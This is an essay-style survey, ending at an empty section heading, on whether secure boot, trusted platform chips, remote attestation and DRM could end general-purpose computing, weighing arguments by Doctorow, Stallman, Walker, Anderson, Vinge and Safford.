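# Could locked-down hardware end general-purpose computing?

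## What a general-purpose computer is, and how hardware can take control from its owner

A general-purpose computer, such as a laptop, desktop PC or server, can run any program that fits in its memory, including programs its maker never foresaw. Its owner can normally erase the software that came with it and install something else, such as another operating system or a program they wrote themselves. Since the 1990s, writers and engineers have argued over whether controls built into chips could take this power away. In a locked-down design, someone other than the owner decides which software the device will run, and the owner cannot override that decision. Many phones, tablets and games consoles already work like this, and the dispute is over whether other computers will follow.

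### One machine, any program

In 1936 the mathematician Alan Turing described an abstract machine that follows a fixed table of rules to read and write symbols on a tape. Each table suits one job, but some are complex enough to let the machine read another machine's table and do whatever that machine would do. Turing called a machine with such a table universal. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Alan Turing* explains that, in modern terms, the table is a program and the universal machine is the computer. Because a program is itself data, software on one computer can fully simulate another computer.

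Turing (1950), in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, described a general-purpose computer in practical terms. A digital computer has a store, a unit that carries out simple operations, and a control that takes instructions from the store and makes the machine carry them out in order. The instructions are stored as numbers, so a programmer can give the machine a new job by changing the numbers instead of rewiring it. Turing wrote that, speed aside, engineers need not design a new machine for each computing process, because one digital computer with the right program can do them all.

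Universality concerns what a machine can do given enough memory and time, so a universal machine may still be too small or too slow for a particular purpose. The Manchester computer of 1950 held about 165,000 binary digits, or roughly 20 kilobytes, much less than one photograph from a modern phone. It was universal in the same sense as the phone is, but it would have run out of storage or taken too long on the phone's tasks.

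The novelist and digital-rights campaigner Cory Doctorow (2012) argued in a talk, *The Coming Civil War over General Purpose Computing*, that washing machines, phones and cars used to be separate kinds of thing but are now computers in different cases. A modern car is a computer that people ride in, and a pacemaker is one that surgeons implant. A games console differs from a PC mostly in the software it will accept. Williams (2026), in *What Is A Computer?*, an essay for the hardware-hobbyist site Hackaday, does not count a smartphone as a computer, even though the newest phones match a decent laptop in memory and processor speed. Williams blames the software, citing missing programs, an operating system too polished to play with, and Google's recent curbs on installing arbitrary software.

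### How control gets into the hardware

A processor executes whatever instructions reach it, so anyone who wants to control a computer has to control what reaches the processor. Modern devices do this with signatures.

Code signing starts from a hash, a short number that a standard formula computes from a program's bytes. Changing even one byte changes the hash. The party that approves the program holds two linked keys, one private and one public. It uses the private key to turn the hash into a signature. Anyone with the public key can then confirm that the signature belongs to that exact program and that the holder of the private key made it, but the public key cannot be used to make new signatures. A device can therefore check whether a program is approved without containing the private key needed to approve one, so its owner could not find that key even by taking the device apart.

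The root of trust is the component that holds the trusted keys and makes the first check during start-up, so nothing earlier can check it. It is usually a small program in read-only memory, and many PCs add a Trusted Platform Module (TPM), a separate security chip that guards secret keys. *Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture* (Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues), a document from the Internet Engineering Task Force, an internet standards body, uses the term for components that someone, typically the manufacturer, must vouch for because the device generates no evidence about them.

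Secure boot extends the first check upwards, so that each layer of software needs an approved signature before it runs. On PCs the rules come from a specification called UEFI, and the US National Security Agency's *Guidance for Managing UEFI Secure Boot* (2025) describes the order of the checks. The firmware first compares each piece of start-up software with a deny list and treats any match as untrusted. It then compares the remaining software with an allow list of certificates and hashes, accepting matches and rejecting everything else. The procedure checks only the software's identity, not what it would do. A result called Rice's theorem rules out any general method for predicting a program's behaviour from its code.

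An owner who has never opened the firmware menu has had no part in maintaining the lists, keys or certificates. A "key exchange key" authorises changes to the lists, and above it is a platform key, which Microsoft says PC makers control. Many Windows machines made since 2012 contain Microsoft's 2011 certificates. Microsoft set these to expire between June and October 2026, and warned that devices without the 2023 replacements would be out of security compliance.

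Remote attestation lets a distant party learn what software a device is running, from a statement signed by the device's hardware. It is easy to confuse with secure boot, which works inside the device, because both rely on hashes. Secure boot stops an unapproved program, whereas the measuring that attestation needs only records the program's hash and lets it run. Schoen (2003), in *Trusted Computing*, a critique for the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group, called attestation the most revolutionary part of the designs that Microsoft and an industry consortium, the Trusted Computing Group, were then promoting. The power to turn devices away is part of the design. The consortium's *Attestation in the age of AI* (2026) says that the party checking the statement must have privileges to grant or withhold, and that security does not improve if that party only files the results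 where nobody looks.

### A laptop, a bank and a home-made kernel

Birkholz and colleagues begin with a bank whose systems "might refuse to transact" with a machine that is not known to be in a good state. They offer it as an illustration and do not report that any bank does so. On a laptop it would go roughly like this:

1. The owner presses the power button. The processor starts with code in read-only memory, which computes the hash of the bootloader (the small program that loads the operating system) and stores the hash where the bootloader cannot alter it.
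2. If secure boot is on, the firmware also looks the bootloader up in its deny and allow lists, and halts if the bootloader fails.
3. The bootloader runs and takes over the measuring. It hashes the kernel, the core of the operating system, and then starts it. The kernel can do the same for an application such as a browser.
4. The owner tries to log in to the bank. The checking service sends the laptop a nonce, an unpredictable number that prevents anyone from replaying yesterday's report.
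5. The laptop's security hardware signs the stored hashes and the nonce with a built-in key, and attaches the manufacturer's certificate for that key.
6. A verifier, which may be the bank itself or a service the bank trusts, checks the certificate, the signature and the nonce. It then compares the hashes with reference values, a list of known-good software that typically comes from manufacturers.
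7. The bank applies its own policy to the verdict. It may give full access, limited access or none.

A TPM relies on other components to send it the hashes, which it combines into a running value. To add a measurement *m* to the current value *R*, the chip computes a new value, hash(*R*, *m*), and discards the old one. Software can add to this record but cannot set it to an arbitrary value, so a rogue bootloader cannot erase the trace of its own start-up.

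Now suppose the owner has compiled her own kernel to keep an old printer working, and has set up secure boot to accept it. The laptop starts normally, and its report is accurate and validly signed, but the bank denies her access because the kernel's hash matches none of the reference values. As Schoen stressed, a hash distinguishes one program from another but doesn't show whether either is any good. The verifier therefore can't tell a careful private modification from a virus, since both have unknown hashes.

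People used to get round such requirements easily. When Schoen was writing, some online banks claimed to require Microsoft's browser, and customers with other browsers set them to identify themselves as Internet Explorer. Users did the same when Microsoft's MSN site briefly blocked rival browsers. The trick fails against attestation, because the false statement would need a signature and the owner cannot get at the signing key. Birkholz and colleagues write that in many cases a device's user or owner "must not be able to modify or extract keys".

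### Who picks the keys

Every part in that example could also serve the owner. If a virus replaced her kernel, the hash would change too, and she would want to know. Doctorow described two ways to set up the same TPM. Under "lockdown", the chip comes with a set of trusted keys, and a bootloader that isn't signed with one of them will not run. Since the bootloader determines which operating system starts, the owner loses control of all the software above it. Under "certainty", the owner chooses which signers to trust (Doctorow's examples are Ubuntu, the EFF, the ACLU and Wikileaks), the chip reports who signed each bootloader on the disk, and the owner decides what to run. Both setups use the same hardware and cryptography and differ only in who chooses the trusted keys.

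The contrast only roughly fitted the phones of 2012. Apple's iOS ran only code that Apple had approved. Android let the user tick a box and run anything, but it could not check before start-up that the software was what the user thought it was. Doctorow called this freedom without certainty. Someone else may still control an unlocked machine if they have secretly installed spyware on it.

Official descriptions of Secure Boot differ on who decides which software to trust. Microsoft describes it as a way to ensure that a PC starts with only software "trusted by the PC manufacturer". The NSA's announcement of its guidance, reprinted in Intelligence Community News' *NSA shares how to manage UEFI Secure Boot*, refers to software "deemed trustworthy by the device owner". Microsoft's wording is more accurate for a new PC, because Microsoft instructs PC makers to create the keys and store them in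 the firmware. The NSA's wording becomes accurate where the firmware lets the owner replace those keys.

The owner with the home-made kernel can choose the keys and control what runs, as "certainty" promises, but the bank can still refuse her, so she cannot pay her bills. Schoen proposed a remedy called Owner Override, which would let an owner who is physically at the machine have it sign a report describing a state other than the real one. A virus cannot be physically present, so a bank could still detect changes made without the owner's knowledge, and changes the owner made on purpose would stay private.

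Schoen admitted that the override has drawbacks. Game companies could not use attestation to stop cheats, projects that farm out calculations to volunteers' computers could not use it to guard against false results, and publishers could not use it to enforce copying restrictions. Employers would lose little, since they own the machines their staff use. Rules that protect people from their own mistakes would also be hard to enforce. This is probably a more serious problem for banks than Schoen allowed, because a swindler on the telephone could talk a customer through the override and the bank would receive a clean report. There is no technical compromise, because a report that the owner can edit is of little use to anyone who distrusts the owner. Birkholz and colleagues would class it as forged evidence.

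Doctorow has since turned against the chip. *Demon-haunted computers are back, baby*, a January 2024 post on Doctorow's site Pluralistic, concludes that trusted computing modules "don't belong in your devices", partly for security reasons. If owners cannot inspect or override a component, an attacker who gets inside it is hard to detect, and researchers have found malicious software in UEFI firmware. The post also predicts that attestation "inevitably" becomes a way to deny service to people who block advertisements, but its reasoning shows only that companies would have a motive and a tool to do this. The change of mind is easy to understand, because the 2012 talk imagined a chip that owners could configure, while the 2024 post is about the chips that manufacturers ship.

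### Control and surveillance, laws and manufacturers

Control is about which programs may run, while surveillance is about what the device reports and to whom. The same root of trust can support both, but a device can have one without the other. A console that accepts only signed games controls what its owner can run even if it never goes online. A PC with attestation but no secure boot will run any program and report it accurately. Schoen thought critics of the 2003 designs kept missing this distinction. He listed their most common misconception as the belief that the new PCs would be unable to run existing software. The specifications didn't prevent owners from running any program they chose, and the danger was in what other people could do with the device's reports.

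The reports also reduce privacy. Birkholz and colleagues concede that they reveal "a great deal of information" about a device and potentially about its users, and that an attacker who learns of weak firmware can target attacks better. Direct Anonymous Attestation lets a device prove that it belongs to a large set without identifying itself. This hides the owner's identity, but the report must still include the hash of her kernel.

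Either kind of power can come from a law or from a company's own decision. Apple chose to impose its limits on the iPhone in 2012. As examples of legal control, Doctorow imagined an Iranian import rule that admits only computers whose operating systems contain interception back doors, and suggested that the US aviation regulator would want sole control of the signing keys for airliners. An owner who objects to a manufacturer's policy can buy another brand, at least until other brands copy it, while a law binds every seller until the legislature repeals it. A "certainty" design also offers little protection against a government. In Doctorow's scenario, customs officers set each machine's list of trusted keys before it enters the country. Tamper-evident hardware, meant to alert the owner to intruders, then lets a policeman easily see whether the owner has changed the list.

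The bank's decision in the example may matter more to the owner than anything the laptop's manufacturer did, even though the bank never touched the laptop and has no authority over it.

### Three senses of "end"

People who ask whether general-purpose computing will end can have quite different outcomes in mind.

Prohibition means that owning or selling an unlocked computer is illegal. The evidence for it would be statutes, and governments enforcing them.

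Scarcity means that unlocked computers are legal but hard to buy, too expensive or too weak. The evidence for it comes from prices, sales and performance. Turing's conditions about speed and storage matter here because an unlocked machine twenty years behind the locked ones would still be universal but useless for many purposes.

Exclusion means that unlocked computers are on sale, but banks, governments, websites and apps don't accept them. Schoen feared this outcome in 2003, in which owners remain free to alter their software but may lose the ability to interact with other computers if they do. To show that exclusion is happening, someone would have to count the services that require attestation and find out which machines they reject.

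Evidence for one of these is not evidence for the others. A bank can reject a home-made kernel while the laptop running it remains legal and cheap. A ban on selling unlocked machines could leave millions of old ones in use, with every website still serving them. Williams recommends single-board Linux computers and the Steam Deck, a handheld games machine, as better for tinkering than a flagship phone, though much less powerful. The open sale of these machines is evidence against prohibition, but their lower power makes it only partial evidence against scarcity, and it doesn't show whether a bank's server would accept them.

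If enough services blocked unlocked machines, fewer people would buy them and manufacturers might stop making them. Establishing this would require evidence about how buyers and manufacturers respond, which a bank's login policy does not provide.

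## The case that lock-down could end general-purpose computing

Writers who expect lock-down to end general-purpose computing have argued mostly by asking who would gain from controlling other people's computers and what would stop them. The main texts date from 1997 to 2011, and most grew out of disputes over copying music, films and books. The writers agree about the danger but not about who will bring it about, and only some expect a law against unlocked machines.

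### Doctorow's four premises

Doctorow (2011), in *The Coming War on General Computation*, a talk at a hackers' congress, treated the copyright disputes as a rehearsal for a longer fight over computers themselves. The argument has four premises:

1. Every powerful interest will sooner or later want some program stopped.
2. Nobody knows how to build a computer that runs every program except the unwanted one.
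3. The nearest substitute is a complete computer with hidden supervision that its owner cannot remove.
4. The supervision fails to stop the unwanted program, and lawmakers respond with stronger rules.

Doctorow supported the first premise by pointing to how many other things have become computers. Radio regulators used to rely on a radio's properties staying the same after it left the factory, but loading a different program can turn a software-defined radio from a baby monitor into an air-traffic transmitter. When the US Federal Communications Commission first considered such radios, it invited comments on whether to require trusted computing hardware in all of them. Doctorow expected lobbies far stronger than Hollywood to make similar requests about self-driving cars, 3D printers and machines that assemble biological material. Not all of their fears would be foolish, and he admitted that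 some programs "will even freak me out".

Doctorow illustrates the second premise by comparing wheels with cars. Bank robbers escape on wheels, but no legislature would try to redesign the wheel, because nobody can make one that works for everybody except robbers, and everybody can see how much depends on wheels. A ban on hands-free phones in cars is a more reasonable request, even if people dispute the evidence for it, because a car without the phone is still a car. Doctorow claims that lawmakers think a computer is like the car, when it is really like the wheel. A spreadsheet is a program, and a machine that can run any program can run that one, so an engineer can't leave it out as if it were a separate feature. He thinks lawmakers miss this because they apply a rule of thumb that works for almost everything else they regulate, not because they are stupid or wicked.

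Companies that ask for an "appliance" want a computer that only streams music or only plays approved games. Unlike a blender, such a computer could still do other jobs, because its processor could run any program. The manufacturer therefore adds code signing and monitoring software to keep the owner from installing other programs or stopping the ones already there. Cory Doctorow called the result "a fully functional computer with spyware on it out of the box". For example, Sony sold six million music CDs with software that secretly installed itself, hid its presence and blocked attempts to read the songs. Nintendo's 3DS games console checked its firmware for alterations and disabled itself if it found any.

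"Spyware" describes Sony's discs better than it describes a console, because most people who buy a console know that it plays only approved games, and a signature check works just as well when everyone knows about it. But the argument doesn't depend on secrecy, since a machine is locked down if its owner cannot remove the supervision.

### How a failed rule leads to a stronger one

Doctorow drew the fourth premise from the history of copy protection. Companies that sold programs on floppy disks deliberately added defects to the disks, or made the customer plug in a special device or look up words in a bulky manual. Paying customers could not back up their disks, and the device took up a port. Pirates patched the check out of the program, and once there were networks they could send the patch to everybody.

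Publishers then turned to digital rights management (DRM), which uses software and hardware to restrict copying. A publisher encrypts a film and supplies a player that unlocks it. The publisher then has to stop customers from saving the unlocked film or finding the key inside the player. Some customers will manage one or the other, so the publisher also has to stop them from sharing the film, explaining how they did it, or passing on the key. By 1996 the publishers had turned to the law. Doctorow said the World Intellectual Property Organization's copyright treaty of that year led to laws against extracting such secrets and telling people how to do it. Copying still kept getting easier. At the time of the talk, the US Congress was considering the Stop Online Piracy Act, which Doctorow said would have banned tools that people could use to get around website blocks.

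A rule that fails in this way keeps its supporters, because they can blame the failure on the rule not going far enough. Doctorow added in the 2012 talk that a government that thinks DRM has solved a problem will be tempted to outlaw telling people anything that might undermine the DRM.

Richard Stallman's 1997 short story *The Right to Read* follows the same process to its end. Stallman founded the GNU Project, which writes software that anyone may study and change. In the story, set in 2047, a student can go to prison for letting a friend read his books, and every book contains a monitor that reports who reads it. People once skipped the monitor by using debuggers, tools that let a programmer inspect and alter a running program. A judge then ruled that this had become the debuggers' main use, and their developers went to prison. Vendors now sell only numbered copies, and only to licensed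 and bonded programmers. Operating-system kernels that users can modify are illegal for the same reason. A computer owner who had one could not install it without the root password, which gives full control of the machine, and neither the FBI nor Microsoft's support staff will give that out.

In the story, general-purpose computers end up banned even though nobody set out to abolish them. Anything that defeats a restriction on a program is itself a program, so a court that wants to protect the restriction has to outlaw programs that defeat it, and then the systems that would run them. This fills in a step that Doctorow's fourth premise leaves vague, although a story can only show that the step is conceivable.

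The premise also requires a reason to expect escalation to continue. Doctorow argued that copyright bills advance as far as they do because hardly anyone takes copyright seriously. Countries send experts in water, health and agriculture to the UN's copyright negotiations, and Canadian governments introduced one bill after another that Parliament never voted on. He inferred that industries taken more seriously would get further. The same facts could support the opposite conclusion. If careless rules survive because nobody examines them, a careless bill about software in airliners might be harder to pass, because it would draw in aviation engineers and well-funded opponents. Congress shelved the piracy bill a few weeks after the talk, following widespread protest.

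### Walker's route, which needs no ban

John Walker, a programmer who wrote Speak Freely, a free internet telephone with strong encryption, believed through the late 1990s that nobody could bring the internet back under central control. But *The Digital Imprimatur* (Walker, 2003) explains how it could happen. An imprimatur was the licence to print that church or state once issued. In Walker's modern version, people accept a series of improvements, each of which deals with a real nuisance, so no one has to forbid anything.

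The first step is the certificate, a digital ID for a person, computer, program or document. Certificates would replace passwords and let people block junk mail by its true sender. The second step is trusted computing. A trusted machine checks the operating system's certificate before starting it and each program's certificate before running it, which would stop most of the worms then spreading by email. Walker's mail log was recording more than 250 copies of a single worm every day. With DRM, the third step, publishers would be willing to put their catalogues online. The last step is a "Secure Internet", which carries no data without the sender's certificate and no web page without a certificate from an official registry. Its promoters would present it as protection against fraudsters, terrorists and people who prey on children. Walker wrote much of the paper in the voice of such a promoter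 to show how persuasive each step would sound by itself.

Together they shut out any unapproved machine. New computers will not start an operating system that no authority has certified. Older computers will, and for a transitional period they can connect using certificates held in software, but eventually other machines will reject connections from computers they can't identify. A supplier can also revoke the certificate of a program that people have already installed, after which the program works only on machines that never go online again. The owner of an uncertified computer, such as the woman with the home-made kernel whom one bank turned away, could therefore still run any program on it but could connect to almost no other machines.

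Friends told Walker that users would never put up with this. He answered with evidence from home broadband. In the internet's original design every connected machine was an equal, able to publish as well as to receive. Home routers changed that through network address translation (NAT), which lets several computers share one internet address:

1. A computer in the house contacts a website.
2. The router records the connection and sends the request on under the shared address.
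3. When the reply arrives, the router looks up the record and passes the reply to the right computer.
4. If a machine outside tries to start a connection, the router finds no record of it and discards the data.

A household behind a router that uses network address translation (NAT) cannot host its own website, and two such households cannot connect without a third machine to relay between them. Most households neither noticed nor cared that they had lost their equal standing on the network. Walker concluded that anyone who predicts a revolt against the later restrictions has to explain why they would provoke one when NAT did not.

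Walker offered no survey and relied on the absence of complaint. NAT blocked incoming connections, which few households had been using, and gave some protection from attack in return. Walker acknowledged that a knowledgeable owner could still configure the router to let connections in. The lack of complaint about NAT is good evidence that most people would not miss the ability to start an uncertified operating system, but much weaker evidence that they would accept an identity certificate attached to every page they visit. Walker also mentioned that Intel had put a readable serial number in its Pentium processors, and that users could switch it off after a public outcry.

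Walker expected the system to have flaws. The early scrambling of satellite television was easy to defeat, but each new generation of decoder was harder, until so few people could still watch for free that broadcasters lost almost nothing. He thought locked-down computers would likewise become harder to defeat over a decade or more. He expected nearly all new machines to include trusted computing by 2010 and the Secure Internet to arrive between 2008 and 2015. Those years passed without any universal certificate. He added that a devastating worm might lead governments to require the whole scheme at once.

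### A switch that nobody can afford to use

Ross Anderson, a security researcher at Cambridge, thought ordinary competition between software companies could lead to a similar result. *'Trusted Computing' Frequently Asked Questions* (Anderson, 2003) described a security chip that releases decryption keys only if the start-up hashes match an approved state. In any other state, the computer still runs ordinary programs but cannot read the protected files. The owner can turn the system off, but Anderson warned that by 2008 the cost of doing so might be "simply intolerable".

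Lock-down makes it more expensive for a business to switch software when it holds other people's protected files. Anderson imagined a law firm that wants to move from Microsoft Office to a free rival. In 2003 it would have to install the new software, retrain its staff and convert its documents. Five years later it might hold protected documents from a thousand clients, and it would need a signed certificate from each client before it could move them. Anderson drew on a finding from software economics that a software company is worth roughly what it would cost all its customers to switch to competitors. A dominant company can therefore grow by making it more expensive to leave. This gives Microsoft a motive for lock-down that is unrelated to piracy or viruses and would remain even if every lobby in Doctorow's first premise lost interest.

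Lock-down could make the legal freedom to modify software nearly useless with little change to the law. Anderson reported that IBM and HP had apparently started work on a trusted-computing version of Linux, the best-known free operating system. Its licence would still let anyone read and alter the code, but an altered copy would lose its certificate and, with it, access to protected files and services.

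Anderson's first version, *TCPA / Palladium Frequently Asked Questions* (2002), drew objections from supporters of the chip. One reply, *tcpa rebuttal*, accused it of lumping together the chip's specification, Microsoft's plans and DRM, and compared trusted computing to encryption, which has good and bad uses. This is a reasonable defence of the chip, since the same hardware can guard an owner's own keys. But it doesn't answer the argument about the law firm, which depends on what software companies would gain from the chip, not on whether the chip has other uses.

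Stallman's 2002 essay *Can You Trust Your Computer?* called the same technology "treacherous computing" and described it as a plan to stop PCs from working as general-purpose computers. The machine would hold keys that its owner could not see, and programs would keep downloading new rules about what the owner could run or read. In some versions, a company would have to authorise the operating system, so free ones could not be installed.

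A postscript to the essay makes that claim harder to sustain. It cites a Microsoft Research presentation of October 2002, according to which existing operating systems and applications would go on running under Palladium, the company's version of the scheme. Stallman used this to show that viruses would go on running too. He was right, but in that case so would free software, and what remained of the threat was Anderson's: a machine that runs everything and cannot open what other people send. (Stallman himself judged in 2015 that the PC security chip had failed as a means of enforcing DRM, and in 2022 that its successor had made the danger real.)

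The essay argues more convincingly about why people would accept lock-down. Many people used Microsoft's Word format because their correspondents did. If only a treacherous-computing machine could open the latest Word documents, each person would have a good reason to buy one, even if all of them would have preferred that nobody did. Stallman concluded that people could resist only by organising. He also pointed to proposals in Congress, including a bill known as the CBDTPA, that would have required every computer to support the technology and prohibited connecting old computers to the internet. The CBDTPA failed. Its sponsor was Senator Fritz Hollings, after whom Anderson nicknamed the security chip the "Fritz" chip.

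### A regulator's share of every chip

Vernor Vinge was a computer scientist and a novelist, and Doctorow (2026), a friend and admirer, writes in *Personal computing* that his books draw on both. In *Rainbows End* (2006), a novel set in 2025, Vinge puts control deeper in the machine than any of the other authors do. The Guardian's *Big Brother takes a controlling interest in chips* (2006) describes the novel's Secure Hardware Environment, which reserves some bandwidth and a small part of every semiconductor for regulatory use. MIT Technology Review's review of the novel, *Vinge's Singular Vision*, calls the environment "deeply reliable and unhackable".

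At a conference that year, Vinge said that the police, tax collectors, homeland security, investigators of financial crime and owners of intellectual property all have reasons to want control of hardware (Guardian report, quoted in Boing Boing, 2006). Because their interests coincide, they don't need to conspire. This is close to Doctorow's first premise, except that Vinge's groups all want the same layer in the chip, while each of Doctorow's lobbies wants to stop a different program. Vinge also blamed engineers, who may forget the consequences if the technology is interesting enough.

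Manufacturers build the environment into new chips, old chips become obsolete, and after some years hardly any are left without it, though no one has confiscated a computer. Obsolescence would work equally well for Walker's scheme or Doctorow's, and it is probably the best explanation in these texts of how locked machines could replace unlocked ones.

Vinge's characters also have better reasons for control than a record company does. In the world of *Rainbows End*, according to a reader's review on LibraryThing, modern technology makes mass killing easy, and the US Department of Homeland Security has made the environment compulsory. Whether this would end general-purpose computing depends on whether the reserved part of the chip can block programs or only report on them.

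### Who takes control, and what ends

| Text | Who imposes control | Route | Sense of "end" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctorow, 2011 talk | Lawmakers, pressed by one lobby after another; manufacturers | Supervision built into each machine, then stronger rules when it fails | None directly; scarcity if every seller supervises |
| Stallman, 1997 story | Courts, police and publishers | Bans on software that can defeat copyright controls | Prohibition |
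| Stallman, 2002 essay | Media and computer companies, perhaps with help from Congress | Keys hidden from the owner; pressure to read other people's documents | Exclusion, or prohibition if Congress acts |
| Walker | Vendors, internet providers and governments | Certificates that people accept as conveniences | Exclusion, then scarcity as old machines wear out |
| Anderson | Software companies, above all Microsoft | Files and services that open only on approved machines | Exclusion |
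| Vinge's novel, as Boing Boing quotes it | Security, police, tax and copyright interests | A reserved part of every new chip | Prohibition for new chips and scarcity of old ones, if the layer can block programs |

Exclusion is the most common forecast, and it depends the least on government action. Anderson's version would work even if Congress never passed another law. Walker allowed for either "marketing or mandate", and noted that governments have banned a popular technology outright before. Between 1917 and the end of the First World War, he wrote, it was illegal for an American to possess a working radio transmitter or receiver. That was a wartime measure against a young hobby, however, and a similar ban on computers today would stop the government's own tax office from working.

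### From supervision to a ban

Doctorow's premises support a forecast of supervised computing much better than one of prohibition. Every lobby he describes wants a computer that runs everything except one program, and none wants to abolish computers. A supervised machine gives them roughly that, and it also suits customers who never wanted the blocked program. Doctorow predicted that attempts to control PCs would "converge on rootkits", hidden software with deep control of a machine. He ended the talk by demanding that owners be able to inspect and stop whatever runs on their devices, which would make little sense if the machines were about to become illegal.

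The argument for supervising computers justifies a ban on unlocked ones only if supervision is worthless while unlocked ones are still on sale. This is sometimes true. If a program that designs a dangerous organism runs entirely on its owner's computer, anyone who wants it will buy an unlocked machine. A government that relies on supervision to stop the program must then supervise every machine, and anyone selling unlocked ones becomes an obstacle. A film studio, by contrast, controls the films, so it can refuse to send them to unlocked computers and leave those computers on the market. The kind of end to expect therefore depends on the program that somebody wants to stop. Excluding unlocked machines is enough if the program needs something from other people, such as a film, a file or a bank account, so a government has reason to go as far as prohibition only when the program needs nothing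 from anyone.

Even then, a government has other choices. It could license the gene-assembling machine and leave the computer alone. Walker made a similar point when he argued that burglary is already a crime, so nobody needs a law against crowbars. But he was describing an internet on which certificates identify everyone, and prosecution depends on finding the offender. A government that gives up on supervising programs may well decide to identify people instead, with certificates like those Walker described.

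The prediction that controls will be "wholly ineffective" is compatible with the prediction that they threaten everyone's computer, because a rule can fail to stop the people it targets and still restrict everyone else. Copy protection on floppy disks barely hindered pirates, but it kept paying customers from making working backups. Locks on computers could fail in the same way, with experts breaking them and ordinary owners remaining restricted. General-purpose computing would then survive among a small and perhaps criminal minority, which is close to what Walker expected when he compared the future internet to satellite television.

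Anderson also expected demands for control to grow, but he thought they would grow because controls work, rather than because they fail, as Doctorow argued. Once trusted computers can delete a file by remote order, he argued, the police will use the power against child abuse images, then litigants will use it against libels, and a dictatorship will use it to erase everything a dissident has written. Both arguments are plausible, and a supervised computer could well be useless against pirates but very effective against a dissident who is not an engineer. But together they predict more control whether a particular lock succeeds or fails, so neither result could count against them. The only evidence that could is people refusing the controls, as buyers of Intel's Pentium did. Anderson thought the bad publicity from that episode made Intel pause and then form a consortium with Microsoft and others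 to try again.

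## The case that general-purpose computing will survive

People who expect general-purpose computing to survive usually give one of two reasons. Some think any attempt to suppress it would fail, because people break locks and too much work depends on programmable machines. Others think lock-down does most people good and leaves everyone else free to buy a different machine. Some of the writers who feared lock-down most were also among the firmest believers that suppression would fail.

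### Locks that don't hold

DRM has to hide a secret inside a device that belongs to the person it is meant to restrain, and both Doctorow and Stallman expected that somebody would always defeat it and share the result. Their opponents agreed. David Safford (2002), in *Clarifying Misinformation on TCPA*, called DRM "stupid" because "it can never be effective", although he was an IBM researcher defending the very chip that Stallman and Anderson attacked. (TCPA was the Trusted Computing Platform Alliance, the consortium that became the Trusted Computing Group.)

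Safford added that the chip's designers built it to resist hostile software, not its owner. The goals of its security evaluation excluded physical tampering. On IBM's machines, the owner could unplug the small board that held the chip. Schoen (2005) reported that attacking such a chip took cheap equipment but a good deal of skill and time. Games console owners had set a precedent by fitting "mod chips", small circuits that defeat the maker's checks. Jordan Lampe, in a comment on CITP Blog's *Fixing Trusted Computing*, expected PC owners to have something similar within weeks.

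All this works best for things that people can copy. One person who decrypts a film can give it to everybody. Remote attestation is harder to defeat for everyone at once, because each chip signs with its own key. If someone extracts a key and publishes it, a bank can reject that key, leaving other owners no better off. The woman with the home-made kernel could forward the bank's challenge to a second, unmodified laptop and return its answer, but she would still need to keep an approved machine.

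### Other countries, offices and programmers

A government that banned unlocked computers would also have to stop people from buying them abroad or building them from open hardware, whose published designs anyone may use. A country that kept making unlocked computers would gain customers. Stallman's later notes to *The Right to Read* give this argument mixed support. By his account, President Lula of Brazil effectively blocked a treaty that would have spread American rules against breaking copy protection across the Western Hemisphere. The United States then got similar rules into agreements with Australia, Mexico and Costa Rica. However, the countries that accepted those rules gave up rather little, and a country with factories making unlocked computers would have more to lose.

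Doctorow's history of the office PC suggests that businesses would resist too. In the days of mainframes, the large shared computers that companies ran centrally, employees could do only what the computer department allowed. Some risked dismissal by bringing in PCs to run spreadsheets such as VisiCalc and Lotus 1-2-3, and the companies that had fought the machines later made fortunes with them. Doctorow explains this with the economist Friedrich Hayek's idea that the people closest to a job know things about it that nobody at the centre can foresee.

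This is a good reason for a company to want programmable machines, but its staff and people at home may not have them. Doctorow observed that many employers install their own keys on employees' phones and laptops so they can read encrypted traffic. A law could also exempt businesses and laboratories while restricting everyone else.

Programmers need computers that can run unapproved programs, because they have to test software that nobody has approved yet. Stallman's story allows for this by letting licensed and bonded programmers have debuggers. Even the student hero can use one, but only for class exercises and behind a special firewall. A classmate gets an illicit debugger that works, but he goes to prison because he tells too many friends and one of them reports him for a reward. In the story, then, people can still break the locks, and the authorities rely on informers to catch them.

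A modern economy needs unlocked computers only where people write software, and console makers already supply special development machines to approved studios, so the answer succeeds against anyone who thinks every home needs one. Licensing would still prevent useful programs from being written, because it would shut out the accountant or biologist who writes a program for one afternoon's work and would never apply for a bond. A government might not notice this loss, since nobody can count the programs that people did not write. Laws against owning a tool also exist outside fiction. Stallman's notes cite a 2006 French law that makes it a crime merely to possess DeCSS, a free program that decrypts DVDs. But that law is much narrower than the one in the story, because DeCSS has one main use and a debugger has thousands.

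### A chip that works for its owner

Safford also objected that Anderson had described a chip that did not exist. In his first set of questions and answers, Anderson wrote that the chip would take charge when the PC started, compare the hardware with an approved list and look for revoked serial numbers. Safford, who had a machine with the chip running both Windows and Linux, replied that the chip only receives data and returns results. It cannot control what the processor executes, and the specification contained no list of approved hardware or revoked serial numbers. Proving to a stranger that a computer has a genuine chip requires the manufacturer to have recorded the chip's built-in key, and IBM had never recorded any because no customer had asked.

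The chip can protect secrets from thieves and viruses. It generates private keys internally and never releases them unencrypted. It can also "seal" the owner's files with the kind of lock Anderson described, which opens only if the start-up hashes match. If a virus alters the operating system, or a thief starts the laptop from another disk, the hashes differ and the data stay encrypted. The owner needs nobody's approval for any of this. In January 2003 IBM released a free Linux driver for the chip, which Safford (2003) offered in *Open Source TCPA driver and white papers* as a way for people to test the hardware themselves.

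Stanford Cyberlaw's *Safford II* (2002) judged that Safford "correctly clarifies" some of the misconceptions behind the early debate, and he was right about the chip IBM was then selling. But he dismissed as speculation Anderson's forecast that the chip would move inside the main processor, where owners would find it harder to get at. Many PC processors now include the chip's functions. Safford also declined to defend Microsoft's Palladium, the larger hardware and software scheme that worried Anderson most.

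Anderson (2002) wrote in *Stefek Zaba's rebuttal*, a mailing-list message disputing the claims of a defender at Hewlett-Packard, that a senior person at Intel had admitted to him in April that DRM was an aim, and that Bill Gates had since confirmed it. The Intel remark rests on Anderson's word, but his more general point, about who pays for security, doesn't depend on it. Some defenders had argued that technology able to stop a customer from copying a film could also stop an insurer from copying a patient's medical records, so people who wanted privacy had to accept DRM. Anderson replied in *Ross's TCPA paper* that most security systems "promote the interests of the people who pay for them", and that no American health insurer would settle for reading a patient's records once. Even if the patient and the film studio had identical chips, only the studio could dictate terms.

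### Do buyers choose it?

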